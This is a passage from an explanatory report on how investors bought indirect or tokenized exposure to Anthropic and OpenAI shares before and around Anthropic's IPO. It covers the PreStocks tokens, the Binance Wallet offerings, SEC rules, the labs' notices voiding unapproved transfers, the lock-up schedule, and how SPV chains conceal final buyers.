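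Independent auditors could have confirmed whether the tokens were backed. In April 2026, eight months after the launch, a PreStocks spokesperson told DL News that the promised reports were still in progress (*A trader made $1.5m buying Anthropic 'shares' on Solana*). PreStocks had not published any by 13 May, according to CoinMarketCap's *Anthropic and OpenAI Warn Pre-IPO Token Structures Are Invalid*. Buyers therefore had to rely on PreStocks' own claim that the tokens were backed, though the lack of reports doesn't prove that the claim was false.

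A holder can sell tokens to another trader or ask PreStocks to redeem them. As blocmates described it, redemption works like this:

1. The holder passes an identity check and emails PreStocks the number of tokens, which must meet a minimum value, and the lowest acceptable price.
2. The holder pays a nonrefundable fee, and PreStocks freezes the tokens.
3. The SPV tries to sell a matching amount of its holdings privately, starting with the riskiest.
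4. If it succeeds, the holder receives USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and PreStocks destroys the tokens. If it sells only part, the holder gets part of the money and the remaining tokens back.

PreStocks does not guarantee that the SPV will find a buyer. It might not, if the lab's board refuses to approve the sale.

PreStocks checks the identity of people who create or redeem tokens, but smaller holders can trade without a check. It also bars residents of the United States, the EU, Singapore and some sanctioned places. That ban is hard to reconcile with unchecked trading, because when two people trade tokens between anonymous wallets, PreStocks may not learn where either lives unless one of them later asks to redeem.

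### How a price parts from the last funding round

In mid-April 2026, the PreStocks Anthropic token traded at about $911. Anthropic's February funding round had valued the company at $380 billion, which DL News put at between $259 and $346 a share, presumably because it was unsure how many shares existed. Taking the higher figure, the buyer of one token paid $565 more than the round price:

($911 − $346) ÷ $346 = 163%

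With the lower figure, the premium was 252%. The token's price implied that Anthropic was worth between about $1 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

Most of that premium also applied to shares sold without a blockchain. Hiive, a conventional marketplace, listed Anthropic shares at $849 at the same time, so the token cost only about 7% more. PreStocks' spokesperson said that the price in the last round has no bearing on secondary prices. The February figure was also out of date, and the $965 billion valuation in Anthropic's May round was much closer to the one the token implied.

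But the token's price could drift a long way, and by 12 May it implied a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to a post by Marcin Kazmierczak quoted in The Defiant's *Anthropic Flags Unauthorized Tokenized Shares*. The post argued that the last verified round and authorized trades are better guides to a private company's value. Kazmierczak had a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of RedStone, which supplies price data to blockchain services, but the objection to relying on such a small market is sound.

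The lab's own restrictions help keep the price of a token different from the price of the exposure behind it. If tokens cost $911 and the exposure costs $849, a trader could in theory supply the exposure, have PreStocks create a token and sell it for a $62 profit, less fees. As more traders did this, the token's price should fall. But the trade depends on finding more Anthropic exposure, and the company was refusing to approve new holders. If tokens are too cheap, a trader has to buy them and redeem them, which is slow.

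Another problem with the price was that large holdings could not be sold at it, as a trader with a $1.5 million paper profit discovered. The trader owned 2,593 of the 8,227 Anthropic tokens, worth about $2.4 million at the quoted price of $911 each. When DL News simulated a sale, the best result was about 950 tokens for $572,000, a third below the quoted price. The trading services could not handle the rest. According to CoinMarketCap's figures, the pools of money available to buy Anthropic tokens held about $350,000 in mid-May, while the SPV held roughly $23 million of assets. Only a few holders could have sold quickly at close to the quoted price.

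Even when Anthropic was about to list, live market estimates of its value were far higher than its board's. A footnote in the company's October filing implied that the board had valued the stock at about $71.43 a share, or $1.2 trillion in total, a month or so earlier, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The IPO price of $83 was 16% above the board's figure, and the first trade on Nasdaq was 56% above it.

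### Two IPOs without enough shares

When Anthropic went public, crypto platforms tried to sell tokens at the IPO price, so buyers could profit if the stock opened higher. Binance Wallet, a service tied to the Binance exchange, took orders on 18 November, the day before trading began. It charged $87.15 a token, which was the IPO price plus 5%. It capped orders at 500 million USDC and did not guarantee that customers would receive any tokens, according to CoinLab's *Binance Wallet sets 500M USDC cap for Anthropic xStocks event* (2026).

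Customers reached the cap within hours. Minutes after the stock began trading, Binance Wallet announced that it did not have enough shares to fill their orders, according to *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It said it would refund everyone and divide the tokens it had among eligible customers for free, in proportion to what each had committed.

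The customers were due to get their money back, but most of the profit they had hoped for was gone. Anthropic opened at $111.50, 28% above what they had agreed to pay. At that price, they would have been about $140 million ahead if Binance Wallet had filled every order. To do so, Binance Wallet needed roughly 5.7 million shares, or 0.6% of the initial offering. Underwriters decide who gets shares in an IPO, and taking $500 million in orders does not entitle a platform to any.

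Binance Wallet had already faced this problem in June, when investors in SpaceX's IPO asked for more than four times as many shares as the company was selling. Binance Wallet's token provider could not get enough shares, so the platform canceled the offer and refunded its customers, who missed an 11% rise at the open. Offering the free tokens in November was an improvement, but Binance Wallet had again taken orders before securing the shares.

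Other platforms were more cautious. Kraken, another exchange, also charged the IPO price plus 5% but promised no allocation. Ondo waited until the stock was trading and sold its tokens at market prices. Securitize (2026), a tokenization company, announced on the first day of trading that Anthropic stock was available on a blockchain. Once a stock is listed, an issuer can buy shares on the exchange to match each token, so it avoids the shortage of shares that affected private-company tokens. But listing also takes away much of the reason to buy a token, at least for people who already have a brokerage account.

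### Are small investors better off with them?

Supporters of these products argue that ordinary people deserve access to companies that now do much of their growth before they list. Someone who bought Anthropic exposure at the February round's valuation and still held it in November would have made a very large gain, but almost nobody outside the company and a small group of wealthy investors could buy it. Tokens also suit people outside the United States who cannot easily open an American brokerage account. More than a million people actively held tokenized stocks by September 2026, according to figures Grigera Naón cites, though most of this market seems to be in companies that are already listed.

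Another argument for tokens and perpetual futures is that they produce a public price at all hours, while private deals may go unreported for weeks. Perpetuals also let pessimists bet on a fall, so their prices may reflect a wider range of opinion than prices in private share sales do. But a constantly changing price is not necessarily informative. In April, all of PreStocks' Anthropic tokens together were worth about $7.5 million, and a single buyer owned almost a third of them.

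The case for giving small investors access to private labs is strong, but tokens are a poor way to provide it. Small investors get the weakest legal claim of anyone in the chain and are the least able to check what backs it. A registered fund can also take small sums, and it publishes accounts and keeps its assets out of reach of the manager's creditors. But it does not offer pure exposure to one lab. Perpetual futures do, without depending on anyone's right to hold shares. Bankless' *Anthropic Slams Tokenized Equity Instruments* reported that they moved less than PreStocks' tokens after Anthropic's warning in May 2026, and this independence helps explain why. Buyers of these futures instead risk losing their whole deposit in a thin market.

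Taft's *So You Bought Anthropic Secondary Shares* attributes the trouble to a gap between what buyers think they own and what the company recognizes. The law firm proposes closing the gap by having companies keep their stock ledgers on a blockchain. If the token is the ledger entry, transferring it changes the registered owner. Securitize has partnered with Computershare, a large keeper of shareholder records, to offer companies such tokens. A lab that used them could still decide which wallets may hold its shares.

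### What the SEC allows

On 28 January 2026, SEC staff distinguished tokens that a company issues for its own stock from tokens that an unrelated third party creates, according to Cooley's *Statement on Tokenized Securities* (2026). A third party may keep a real share in custody and give the token holder a claim on it, much as brokers do for their customers. Fenwick's *Tokenized Securities Under the Microscope* explains that a third party may instead create a synthetic token, which follows the share's price but conveys none of its rights.

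Securities law applies in every case, even when the asset is on a blockchain. For synthetic tokens, SEC staff look to "the economic reality of the instrument", not its name, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Tokenized Securities* (2026). The issuer may also count as an investment company, which would put it under the same law as a registered fund. The staff's statement is an opinion, not a binding rule. PreStocks also relies on an exemption for sales outside the United States, so American law would mainly affect it if its tokens reached American buyers.

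On 17 September the Commission itself issued a five-year order that lets approved users trade tokenized stocks on certain blockchain venues, which do not have to register as exchanges. The order covers only exchange-listed stocks and excludes synthetic tokens, according to WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026). A token must also carry the same voting, dividend and other rights as the share, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026). OpenAI is privately held, so a token for its shares cannot qualify. A token for Anthropic shares could qualify from 19 November if it met the conditions.

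The SEC's final exemption order for tokenized stock lets unrelated third parties tokenize a company's shares, but the company must get advance notice and a chance to object to trading on the venue. In February, SEC chairman Paul Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce had talked about tokens that companies sponsor themselves. By May, Bloomberg was reporting that the exemption might include tokens made without a company's consent, according to Ledger Insights' *SEC tokenized stock exemption to cover DeFi trading of third party tokens*.

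Companies may well use it. Tokenizers collect the revenue while companies bear the risk (Basar, *Issuers Have 'Little Reason' to Allow 3rd Party Stock Tokenization*, 2026). SIFMA, the trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, asked the SEC in October to address issuer consent, trading limits and beneficial ownership (SIFMA, *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues*, 2026). Atkins called the order an interim step, taken after Congress failed to advance a broader crypto bill. The SEC has asked for comments that could shape permanent rules.

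## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic declared unapproved sales void?

By February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned the public about unapproved share sales, but many people kept buying. On 12 May Anthropic named eight firms that it said had no authority to buy or sell its shares. By the next day, tokens tied to the two labs had fallen by roughly 40%, and investors who had bought Anthropic exposure through brokers were asking each other whether they owned anything. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq six months later, but some of those investors may not find out what they own, if anything, until well into 2027.

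### How the two warnings differed

OpenAI's notice is dated 16 July 2025, about two weeks after Robinhood gave away its OpenAI tokens. Some accounts place it in August, when journalists began writing about it. The Indian news agency IANS published *OpenAI warns against unauthorised equity transactions via various means, including SPVs* on 24 August.

OpenAI's rule requires sellers to get the company's written consent before transferring equity, directly or indirectly, and voids any transfer made without it. OpenAI promised to "vigorously enforce" its restrictions and warned that buyers and sellers might also be liable under securities law. It also said that unapproved deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", which is harsher than anything in Anthropic's notice. If the engineer from the earlier example sold the friend a claim on 1,000 shares and the lab treated the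 deal as void, the engineer would still have the shares. If the lab invalidated the shares themselves, neither of them would have anything. OpenAI did not explain what would give it the power to invalidate shares, and in 2024 it had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units.

OpenAI also acknowledged that some offers of its equity are legitimate, including some indirect ones, so a careful buyer could ask to see the written consent. Anthropic was much stricter. It required board approval for any transfer of its stock, or of any interest in it, and barred SPVs from acquiring stock. It told anyone who received an offer of even an indirect investment to "assume that it is invalid".

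The SPVs that bought from FTX's bankruptcy estate apparently had valid paperwork, and court records list them publicly, according to OnlyCFO. An investor who took the declaration literally would assume that no SPV could have valid paperwork, and so would not ask to see it.

Anthropic had begun refusing investment through SPVs before it publicly declared unapproved sales void. TechCrunch's *OpenAI warns against SPVs and other ‘unauthorized’ investments* cited a summer 2025 Business Insider report that Anthropic had told Menlo Ventures to invest its own capital in an upcoming round. Menlo had used an SPV the year before.

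Anthropic's first public statement of the ban is harder to date, because its notice kept the original date, 11 February 2026, through several revisions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) described the earlier version as a post about "stock scams", to which Anthropic added the eight names on 12 May. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026) reported that the May revision also expanded a ban on popular ways to buy the shares, so some of the language about SPVs may date only from May.

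### Eight names and four replies

Restrictions like Anthropic's are ordinary. Most start-ups require board approval for transfers of common stock, according to Axios, and restrictions on preferred stock become much more common once a company is worth more than $10 billion. But The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally* described Anthropic as the first major AI company to publicly identify particular platforms as unauthorized.

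The eight firms were Forge Global, Hiive, Sydecar, Unicorns Exchange, Open Door Partners, Lionheart Ventures, Pachamama and UpMarket. The first four replied to reporters. Sun reports in *Anthropic warns investors to avoid certain secondary market sellers* that the other four did not respond to Bloomberg.

According to ForkLog, Forge told reporters that Anthropic had listed it by mistake and that it was working with Anthropic to remove its name from the list. Forge repeated that it does not handle a private company's shares without that company's explicit approval. It also warned on its Anthropic page that Anthropic would not recognize share sales its board had not approved, according to Quartz.

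Hiive gave much the same defense. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the issuer approves every share transfer Hiive handles. Its chief executive, Sim Desai, complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic had not contacted Hiive before publishing its statement, and said Hiive would "gladly" have worked with it on a joint message.

Forge, Hiive and Anthropic could all have been telling the truth. A platform can advertise a block of shares, find a buyer and only then ask the company to approve the sale. If the company refuses, the platform has still advertised the shares publicly, but it has not completed an unapproved transfer. Hiive was listing Anthropic shares at $849 in April. Sun and *Solana AI PreStocks crash after OpenAI and Anthropic stock transfer warnings* (Roy, 2026) both describe Anthropic's complaint about these two platforms as one about "new offerings", which fits this explanation. Outsiders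 could not check it because Anthropic declined to tell Axios whether it approved any share transfers.

Sydecar described its role as administrative. It requires the sponsor who sets up a vehicle to attest that they have reviewed the documents on whether the shares can be transferred and that they have the necessary consents. This reply is weaker than the others because Sydecar relies on the word of the person with the most to gain from the deal.

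Unicorns Exchange told reporters that it was a matchmaking service rather than a broker, and that the parties it introduced were responsible for judging their own deals. But Idan Miller, a managing partner, wrote to Bloomberg that the firm had stopped offering Anthropic shares after the post, and added, "We hope the company will reconsider."

The firm's figures also suggest how unreliable reports of demand were. Unicorns Exchange claimed to have received more than 50 inquiries in about 90 days from people who wanted to buy over $1 trillion of Anthropic stock. That is an average of roughly $20 billion per inquiry, and the total was about what the whole company was worth on the secondary market. Many inquiries probably came from intermediaries who had no money committed, or who were looking for shares for the same few buyers.

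### How the list shrank

By the end of May, Anthropic had cut the list to Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama and UpMarket. By August it named only Unicorns Exchange, the firm that had publicly said it was no longer offering the shares.

Anthropic did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the May cut, so the reason is uncertain. The Next Web attributed the cut to a backlash. Anthropic may also have checked the firms' explanations and accepted some of them. It had other reasons to want the argument over quickly, since it announced a $65 billion funding round that same week and a confidential IPO filing on 1 June.

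A buyer's position depended on whether the board had approved the transfer, and Anthropic's list of brokers could not show this. In the version of the notice that names only Unicorns Exchange, Anthropic explains that removing a firm does not mean it recognizes or approves any related investment vehicle. The Next Web was therefore wrong to conclude that investors who had bought through the platforms deleted from the list "now have clarity".

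Anthropic also softened its accusation of fraud. In mid-May, according to Quartz, Anthropic warned in its notice that anyone claiming to sell its shares to the general public was "likely either engaged in fraud" or offering something that might be worthless. Anthropic later deleted the reference to fraud from that sentence and kept the rest, though it still described people who send stock certificates to the general public as very likely engaged in fraud. The deletion matters to firms such as Forge, a regulated marketplace whose business depends on its reputation, but it didn't help their customers, because Anthropic still regarded the transfers as void.

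### How far the tokens fell

The market's reaction is easiest to see in the PreStocks tokens, which trade at all hours and have public prices. Published figures for the fall vary widely because they cover two tokens and several periods. The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026) measured the fall from late on 12 May to the following morning. NowPrice's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokens plunge as AI firms reject share transfers* summarized CoinDesk's figures for a full week. All four accounts below took prices from CoinGecko, a data service.

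| Account | Token | Period | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Block | Anthropic | Late 12 May to 13 May | 38%, to about $879 |
| Roy | Anthropic | Late 12 May to 13 May | Nearly 32%, to about $879 |
| Sun | Anthropic | From the notice to the lowest price | As much as 46%, to $762 |
| NowPrice | Anthropic | Seven days | 34% |
| The Block | OpenAI | Late 12 May to 13 May | 46%, to $1,080 |
| NowPrice | OpenAI | Seven days | 39% |

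The Block and Roy give the same final price for the Anthropic token but different percentages, so they must have started from different prices. A fall from $1,400, the price that Roy and ForkLog both report, is 37%. Sun's figure is larger because it measures the fall to a brief low, before the token partly recovered. The weekly falls are smaller than the overnight ones, probably because both tokens had been rising in the days before the notice.

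The starting price of the OpenAI token is less certain. ForkLog reports that it fell from $2,000 to $1,080, which matches The Block's percentage. Roy reports that it traded above $1,300 the day before, dropped to about $900 and then recovered to more than $1,000. The market is so small that a few trades can produce either set of prices.

The token market was small. By The Block's figures, all the Anthropic tokens together were worth about $8.3 million after the fall, and all the OpenAI tokens about $2.2 million. If the number of tokens stayed the same, holders had lost roughly $5 million on the Anthropic tokens and $2 million on the OpenAI tokens. Holders of private funds and forward contracts had far more at stake, but nobody publishes a price for those.

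OpenAI's token fell further than Anthropic's in The Block's figures, even though OpenAI had done nothing comparable to Anthropic's naming of eight firms. The Block and Roy both describe OpenAI's notice as new or updated that week. OpenAI may have edited the page, but the phrase they both quote, that an unapproved deal would carry no economic value, had already appeared in press reports in August 2025. PreStocks began selling its tokens that same month, so its customers had been buying for most of a year while OpenAI's warning was public. They apparently took it seriously only when Anthropic identified particular sellers.

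Even then, the Anthropic token traded at $879, only slightly less than in mid-April and more than twice the highest estimate of the share price in the company's February funding round. Some holders may have thought Anthropic was bluffing, or that PreStocks' vehicle would get paid regardless. Protos' *Anthropic's non-existent blockchain shares are tripping up investors* explained that they had cause to worry because each token represented a contractual claim on an SPV that did not have Anthropic's permission for later transfers or resales. PreStocks had not publicly answered either lab by 13 May, according to CoinMarketCap.

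Investors outside crypto were alarmed too. The Next Web reported that listed funds that had advertised Anthropic exposure also fell sharply. One investor asked a WhatsApp group for family offices, the firms that manage rich families' money, "Are we screwed?" Bloomberg Tax reported similar questions on X, Reddit and Chinese-language social media, and found "little clarity" a week after the notice.

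In InvestmentNews' *Advisors weigh in on pre-IPO risks in the wake of Anthropic announcement*, the investor Schaffer thought that clients who had bought through an unauthorized platform were most likely out of luck. That view assumes that Anthropic's reading of its own rules is final. A court might disagree, particularly about shares issued before the restriction, as Axios pointed out when the list was published.

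### Did either company cancel a sale?

Axios thought Anthropic was "unlikely to do much enforcement". It expected a large-scale effort to be a "titanic legal headache" that could delay the IPO and would only remove some very small investors. It also pointed out that plenty of SPVs claimed access to Anthropic and some had filed documents with the SEC, so Anthropic could easily have found many of them.

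Events so far are consistent with that prediction. Roy reported on 13 May that neither lab had announced any action against token holders. By early December, almost seventeen months after OpenAI promised vigorous enforcement, there was still no public sign that either lab had canceled a particular transfer or sued a buyer, seller or broker over one.

The lack of lawsuits over direct sales is weak evidence that the companies aren't enforcing their rules. A company can enforce its rule by refusing to record a buyer in its ledger, which leaves the buyer to decide whether to sue. Many buyers would rather get their money back quietly from the seller than publicly fight the company whose shares they want. Some contracts also send disputes to private arbitration. Anthropic could therefore have rejected dozens of direct transfers without outsiders knowing.

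The silence is more informative about interests in funds and SPVs that the company had already accepted as shareholders. To stop such a vehicle from selling units to new investors, the company would have had to make demands of the vehicle's manager or go to court, and news of such a campaign against well-connected investors would probably have leaked. The company would also have had to confront people who had financed it when it needed them.

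The warning had some effect even without any of this. Unicorns Exchange stopped offering the shares, and Forge began repeating Anthropic's position to its own customers. The notice also gave prospective buyers who found it a good reason to demand proof of approval. But brokers were reporting a valuation of $1.2 trillion by July, and in September fund managers who already held Anthropic stock were selling exposure in blocks of $20 million or more. Anthropic seems to have shifted business from open marketplaces toward managers already in its ledger, who could sell interests in their funds without asking its board.

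### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had advertised a week earlier. They closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, according to Phillips's *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (2026). Investors who had bought at the opening price of $111.50 were already losing money. By the close on 20 November the shares had fallen to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

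The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriters bought. Anthropic also sold shares privately to some of its suppliers, so it was still choosing some of its new owners in the week that it opened its shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, and that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales after fees. About $2 billion of the $93.5 billion went to existing holders who sold shares, so the private sale must have brought in roughly $25 billion.

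The board has in effect lost its power to approve each buyer of shares that trade on Nasdaq. About 857 million shares changed hands on the first day, and the board could not have reviewed the buyers. Lock-up and similar agreements separately restrict earlier holders. These agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, more than the roughly 13.4 billion outstanding after the offering, because the total includes shares Anthropic may issue later under options, stock awards and convertible notes.

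Those two totals also help explain why reports of Anthropic's value at the IPO disagree. At $83 a share, the 13.4 billion existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The widely quoted $1.5 trillion presumably counts future shares too.

In August, Anthropic had considered a lock-up longer than the customary 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. It settled on a release in stages, which starts much earlier than usual and finishes much later. MarketWatch took these figures from the final prospectus:

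| When | Most shares that may become available |
| --- | --- |
| First trading day | 315 million, held by current and former staff and consultants, and by directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
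| Over the rest of the year | The remainder, in batches after each set of results |

Staff therefore did better than they would have under an ordinary lock-up. The early release covered up to 10% of the group's locked-up securities, subject to other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). At the first day's closing price, 315 million shares were worth about $31 billion. That is more than twice the roughly $14 billion that employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had together sold by June, according to the estimate Wilson relayed. It is unknown how much of the $31 billion staff sold, and MarketWatch points out that the sellers can't be identified from the trading volume.

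The remaining stages are slow, and roughly four-fifths of the 15.5 billion shares will still be locked up even after the release that follows the 2026 results. A large holder such as a venture fund may have to sell in pieces over a year, at prices that depend partly on how many other holders are selling at the same time.

### What indirect holders can expect

No public account seems to exist yet of an SPV investor or forward buyer receiving Anthropic shares, or of a seller refusing to hand them over. Few would be expected, since the first-day release was for staff, consultants and most directors and officers. An SPV that held shares before the IPO would probably have had to wait until at least 15 December, like other outside investors.

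The outcome then depends on what each investor bought. The safest position is an interest in an SPV that Anthropic approved. As each batch of its shares comes off lock-up, the manager can sell them on Nasdaq and distribute the money, or distribute the shares if the SPV's agreement allows it. An investor one or two layers further up has to wait for each manager in turn and pay each one's fees. The investor also bears the risk that the price falls in the meantime, because the manager chooses when to sell.

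The listing removes a practical obstacle for someone who bought a forward contract. While the lab was private, the engineer could not deliver the 1,000 shares without the board's consent. Once the lock-up ends, the engineer can sell the shares on the exchange and pay the buyer, or transfer them to the buyer's brokerage account, without asking the board. An honest seller can therefore honor the contract, even though signing it may have broken the company's rules.

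The staged release could cause a dispute over when the engineer has to deliver. If the lab had listed on Anthropic's terms and the first-day allowance had applied evenly to everyone, the engineer could have sold 100 of the 1,000 shares on the first day. The buyer might expect the proceeds of those 100 immediately, while the engineer might argue that the contract required delivery only after the whole lock-up had ended. Contracts written for a single six-month lock-up may not cover this case. If the price fell between the first release and the last, they would also disagree about who should bear the loss.

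A dishonest seller has a stronger reason to default now that the shares have a public price and are easy to sell. The seller can cite Anthropic's notice and offer to return only the original payment. It is uncertain whether a court would also award the buyer the increase in the shares' value, which is most of what the shares are now worth for anyone who bought in 2024 or 2025.

Buyers in an unapproved SPV that took a direct transfer of shares are worst off, because if the transfer was void, only the original seller can sell the shares when the lock-up ends. Anthropic could avoid a lot of trouble by approving such transfers retroactively, now that it has lost most of its control over who buys its listed shares. No evidence has emerged that it has done so or ruled it out.

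### The comparison with SpaceX

SpaceX seemed more relaxed about who held its shares. A month before it listed, Axios wrote that the company's cap table was "said to be stuffed full of SPVs and other secondary buyers". Its IPO was the largest on record at the time. OnlyCFO argues that companies restrict transfers partly because a messy cap table can delay a listing. SpaceX is only one case, and the description of its shareholders is hearsay, but it suggests that a company in enough demand can list without first clearing out its SPVs. Anthropic was in at least as much demand, so wanting an easier IPO probably doesn't fully explain its strictness.

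SpaceX is also further along, having gone public in June. None of its existing holders sold shares in the IPO, according to The Standard, so anyone who had bought indirectly began with only a paper gain. The shares closed at about $161 on the first day, fell to about $108 by early August and had recovered to around $138 by 19 November, according to Phillips. Investors who had to wait for a manager or a forward seller could not sell as the price moved.

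Up to 797.6 million more SpaceX shares, worth about $110 billion at that November price, are due to come off lock-up on 8 December 2026, a week before the first outside investors in Anthropic can expect to sell. If many sellers of private shares intend to break their promises, buyers of SpaceX shares will probably find out first.

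## Who can find out who the final buyer is?

A lab may be unable to identify the people who ultimately profit from its shares, even if every intermediary tells the truth. Each intermediary learns who its own customer is but usually has no duty to tell the lab or a regulator. The customers may also be in several countries. In March, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Blockbuster IPO Lures Investors Into Murky Private Deals* (2026) described financiers from Silicon Valley to the City of London seeking SPVs with shares in SpaceX and OpenAI.

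### One investor, four intermediaries

Suppose a foreign investor wants exposure to the lab from the earlier examples, which has 10 million shares and is not approving new shareholders. The investor pays $600,000 into a Singapore feeder fund, a fund that passes its money on to another vehicle. The money goes to a vehicle in the Cayman Islands and then to a Delaware SPV. The SPV signs a forward contract with the venture fund that owns two million of the lab's preferred shares. In return for $5 million, the venture fund promises to deliver 100,000 shares after the lab lists.

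| Vehicle | Money raised | Portion that came from the investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore feeder fund | $1 million | 60% |
| Cayman vehicle | $2 million, including the feeder fund's $1 million | 30% |
| Delaware SPV | $5 million, including the Cayman vehicle's $2 million | 12% |

Ignoring fees, the investor has paid for 12,000 of the promised shares, or 0.12% of the lab.

Only the feeder fund's manager deals with the investor. Singapore requires licensed fund managers to check their customers' identities, so the manager will normally collect a passport, an address and an explanation of where the money came from. Singapore may send details of the investment to the tax authority in the investor's home country under the Common Reporting Standard, an international system for exchanging financial information that the United States has not joined.

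The Cayman vehicle's administrator, a firm that handles its paperwork, collects the feeder fund's name. Cayman law also requires identity checks, but the administrator can often rely on checks made by a regulated manager abroad. The Delaware SPV's administrator then collects the Cayman vehicle's name, a tax form and a statement that the vehicle is an accredited investor. That administrator usually checks the names it has against US sanctions lists. It can ask who put money into the Cayman vehicle, but it may accept a list of directors instead.

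Suppose an American broker introduced the Cayman vehicle to the SPV. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) generally requires banks and brokers to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it. The investor's indirect 12% stake in the Delaware SPV is below that threshold. The investor's 30% stake in the Cayman vehicle is above it, so the broker would have to identify the investor if the vehicle were an ordinary company. But for many foreign-managed funds, the broker only has to identify someone who controls the fund. The broker can therefore comply without learning who the investor is.

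| Who | Name it normally receives | What it checks | How it could find the investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab | The venture fund | Whether it approved the fund as a shareholder | Get the fund to disclose the forward contract, then follow the chain |
| The broker | The Cayman vehicle and someone who controls it | Their identities | Ask for the vehicle's investors and the people behind them |
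| The SPV's administrator | The Cayman vehicle | Its documents and usually sanctions lists | Ask the same questions as the broker |
| The SEC | The SPV's managers | Little when the SPV files its form | Examine or investigate the SPV's manager |
| The Treasury | The Cayman vehicle, on the SPV's tax return | Whether the SPV has followed tax law | Open a tax or money-laundering investigation |
| Investment screeners | None, unless someone reports the deal | Nothing until they hear of it | Question the parties, one after another |

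An investigator could still trace the investor. The SPV's records name the Cayman vehicle, the Cayman administrator's records name the feeder fund, and the feeder fund manager's records name the investor. But the investigator would need a reason to start, and would probably need help from the authorities in two other countries. If the investor used a holding company with a hired director, the investigator would have to find one more set of records.

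### What a lab can ask its shareholders

A forward contract does not change the lab's ledger, so the lab has to ask its shareholders to find out who the final buyer is. The lab has the most leverage before it approves a purchase or lets an investor into a funding round, because it can make its approval depend on the answers.

A buyer's usual statement that it is buying for itself is not enough. The venture fund could have made it truthfully when it invested and still signed the forward contract three years later. The lab therefore also needs promises about the future. It could require the fund to:

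- keep the full economic interest in the shares, apart from what the fund's own investors receive
- report any change in who controls the fund, and any investor whose interest passes a set percentage
- confirm each year in writing that it has kept these promises
- let the lab inspect the relevant records, and sell the shares back at a set price if it has broken a promise

What the lab learns depends on how it words its questions. If it asks only who owns the venture fund, the fund can give a complete and accurate list that omits the foreign investor, who owns no part of it. The lab would have to ask whether the fund has promised the shares, or their value, to anyone else. If the lab learns about the Delaware SPV this way and asks it to name everyone with an interest of 10% or more, the SPV would name the Cayman vehicle. It would have to find and name the foreign investor only if the question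 covered indirect interests.

Some funds will refuse to say who their investors are because they have promised them confidentiality. Others may not know who is behind an investor that is itself a fund. A lab short of money may have to accept this. Anthropic had far more offers of money in 2026 than it could take, so it was in a good position to insist on answers, though it is unclear how much information it asked for.

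### How a lab could check the answers

A lab can check some answers with little effort. It can compare the buyer's name with the name on the bank account used to pay for the shares, since a payment from a third party suggests someone else is the real investor. It can ask for a fund's audited accounts, where a promise to deliver $5 million of shares should appear. It can also have someone reply to a broker's advertisement and ask which shareholder will supply the shares.

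Anthropic included an email address in its notice about unauthorized sales for reporting people who claim to sell its stock or advertise access to it. Someone who receives an offer can forward the sales documents, which may name the SPV's manager and sometimes the shareholder it deals with. Tips are much more likely to expose a widely advertised SPV than a private contract between a fund and one wealthy buyer, because nobody outside that contract needs to know about it.

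A lab also has legal reasons not to investigate hidden buyers too eagerly. If it learns of an unapproved transfer and does nothing, it may lose the right to reject it. It may also have to count all the investors in an SPV as shareholders under SEC rules if it learns why they are using that SPV.

### What SPV managers tell the SEC

An SPV that raises money privately in the United States usually files Form D with the SEC within 15 days of its first sale. The SPV must list its managers and promoters, the amount it has raised, the number of investors so far and anyone it pays to find them. It doesn't have to name the investors or the company whose shares it will hold, although many sponsors put the company's name in the SPV's name.

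A lab can search for those names. By late May 2026, *Anthropic, PBC* (2026), from the anonymous website IPO Monitor, listed 16 vehicles that had filed Form D and supposedly held Anthropic shares. Neither the list nor the forms prove that a vehicle holds shares, because an SPV can file Form D before it has acquired anything. The lab could still contact the vehicles' managers and ask where their shares came from.

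In the example, the Delaware SPV would report how many investors it has, counting the Cayman vehicle as one. The Cayman vehicle and the feeder fund would probably file nothing if they sold only to people outside the United States.

Fund managers file Form ADV when they register with the SEC, and many who are exempt from full registration have to complete parts of it. For each private fund, the manager reports the fund's size, the number of investors, the approximate percentage owned by people outside the United States, and the names of firms such as its auditor and administrator. If the Delaware SPV's manager files the form, anyone can see that people outside the United States own at least 40% of the SPV, but not who they are.

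Larger registered advisers also file the confidential Form PF, on which they have had to report what percentage of a fund belongs to various types of investors, including sovereign wealth funds. An official who saw a high percentage for sovereign wealth funds would at least know which fund to ask about. But the manager of a single SPV may be too small to file, and a state-owned investor that used two intermediate vehicles might appear under another category.

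These forms also rely on managers to classify themselves correctly, which Adit failed to do for years. The SEC can obtain investors' names by examining an adviser's records or issuing a subpoena. It generally does this when it suspects wrongdoing, but a foreign investor who buys a small interest in an SPV may not have broken any securities law.

### What the Treasury collects

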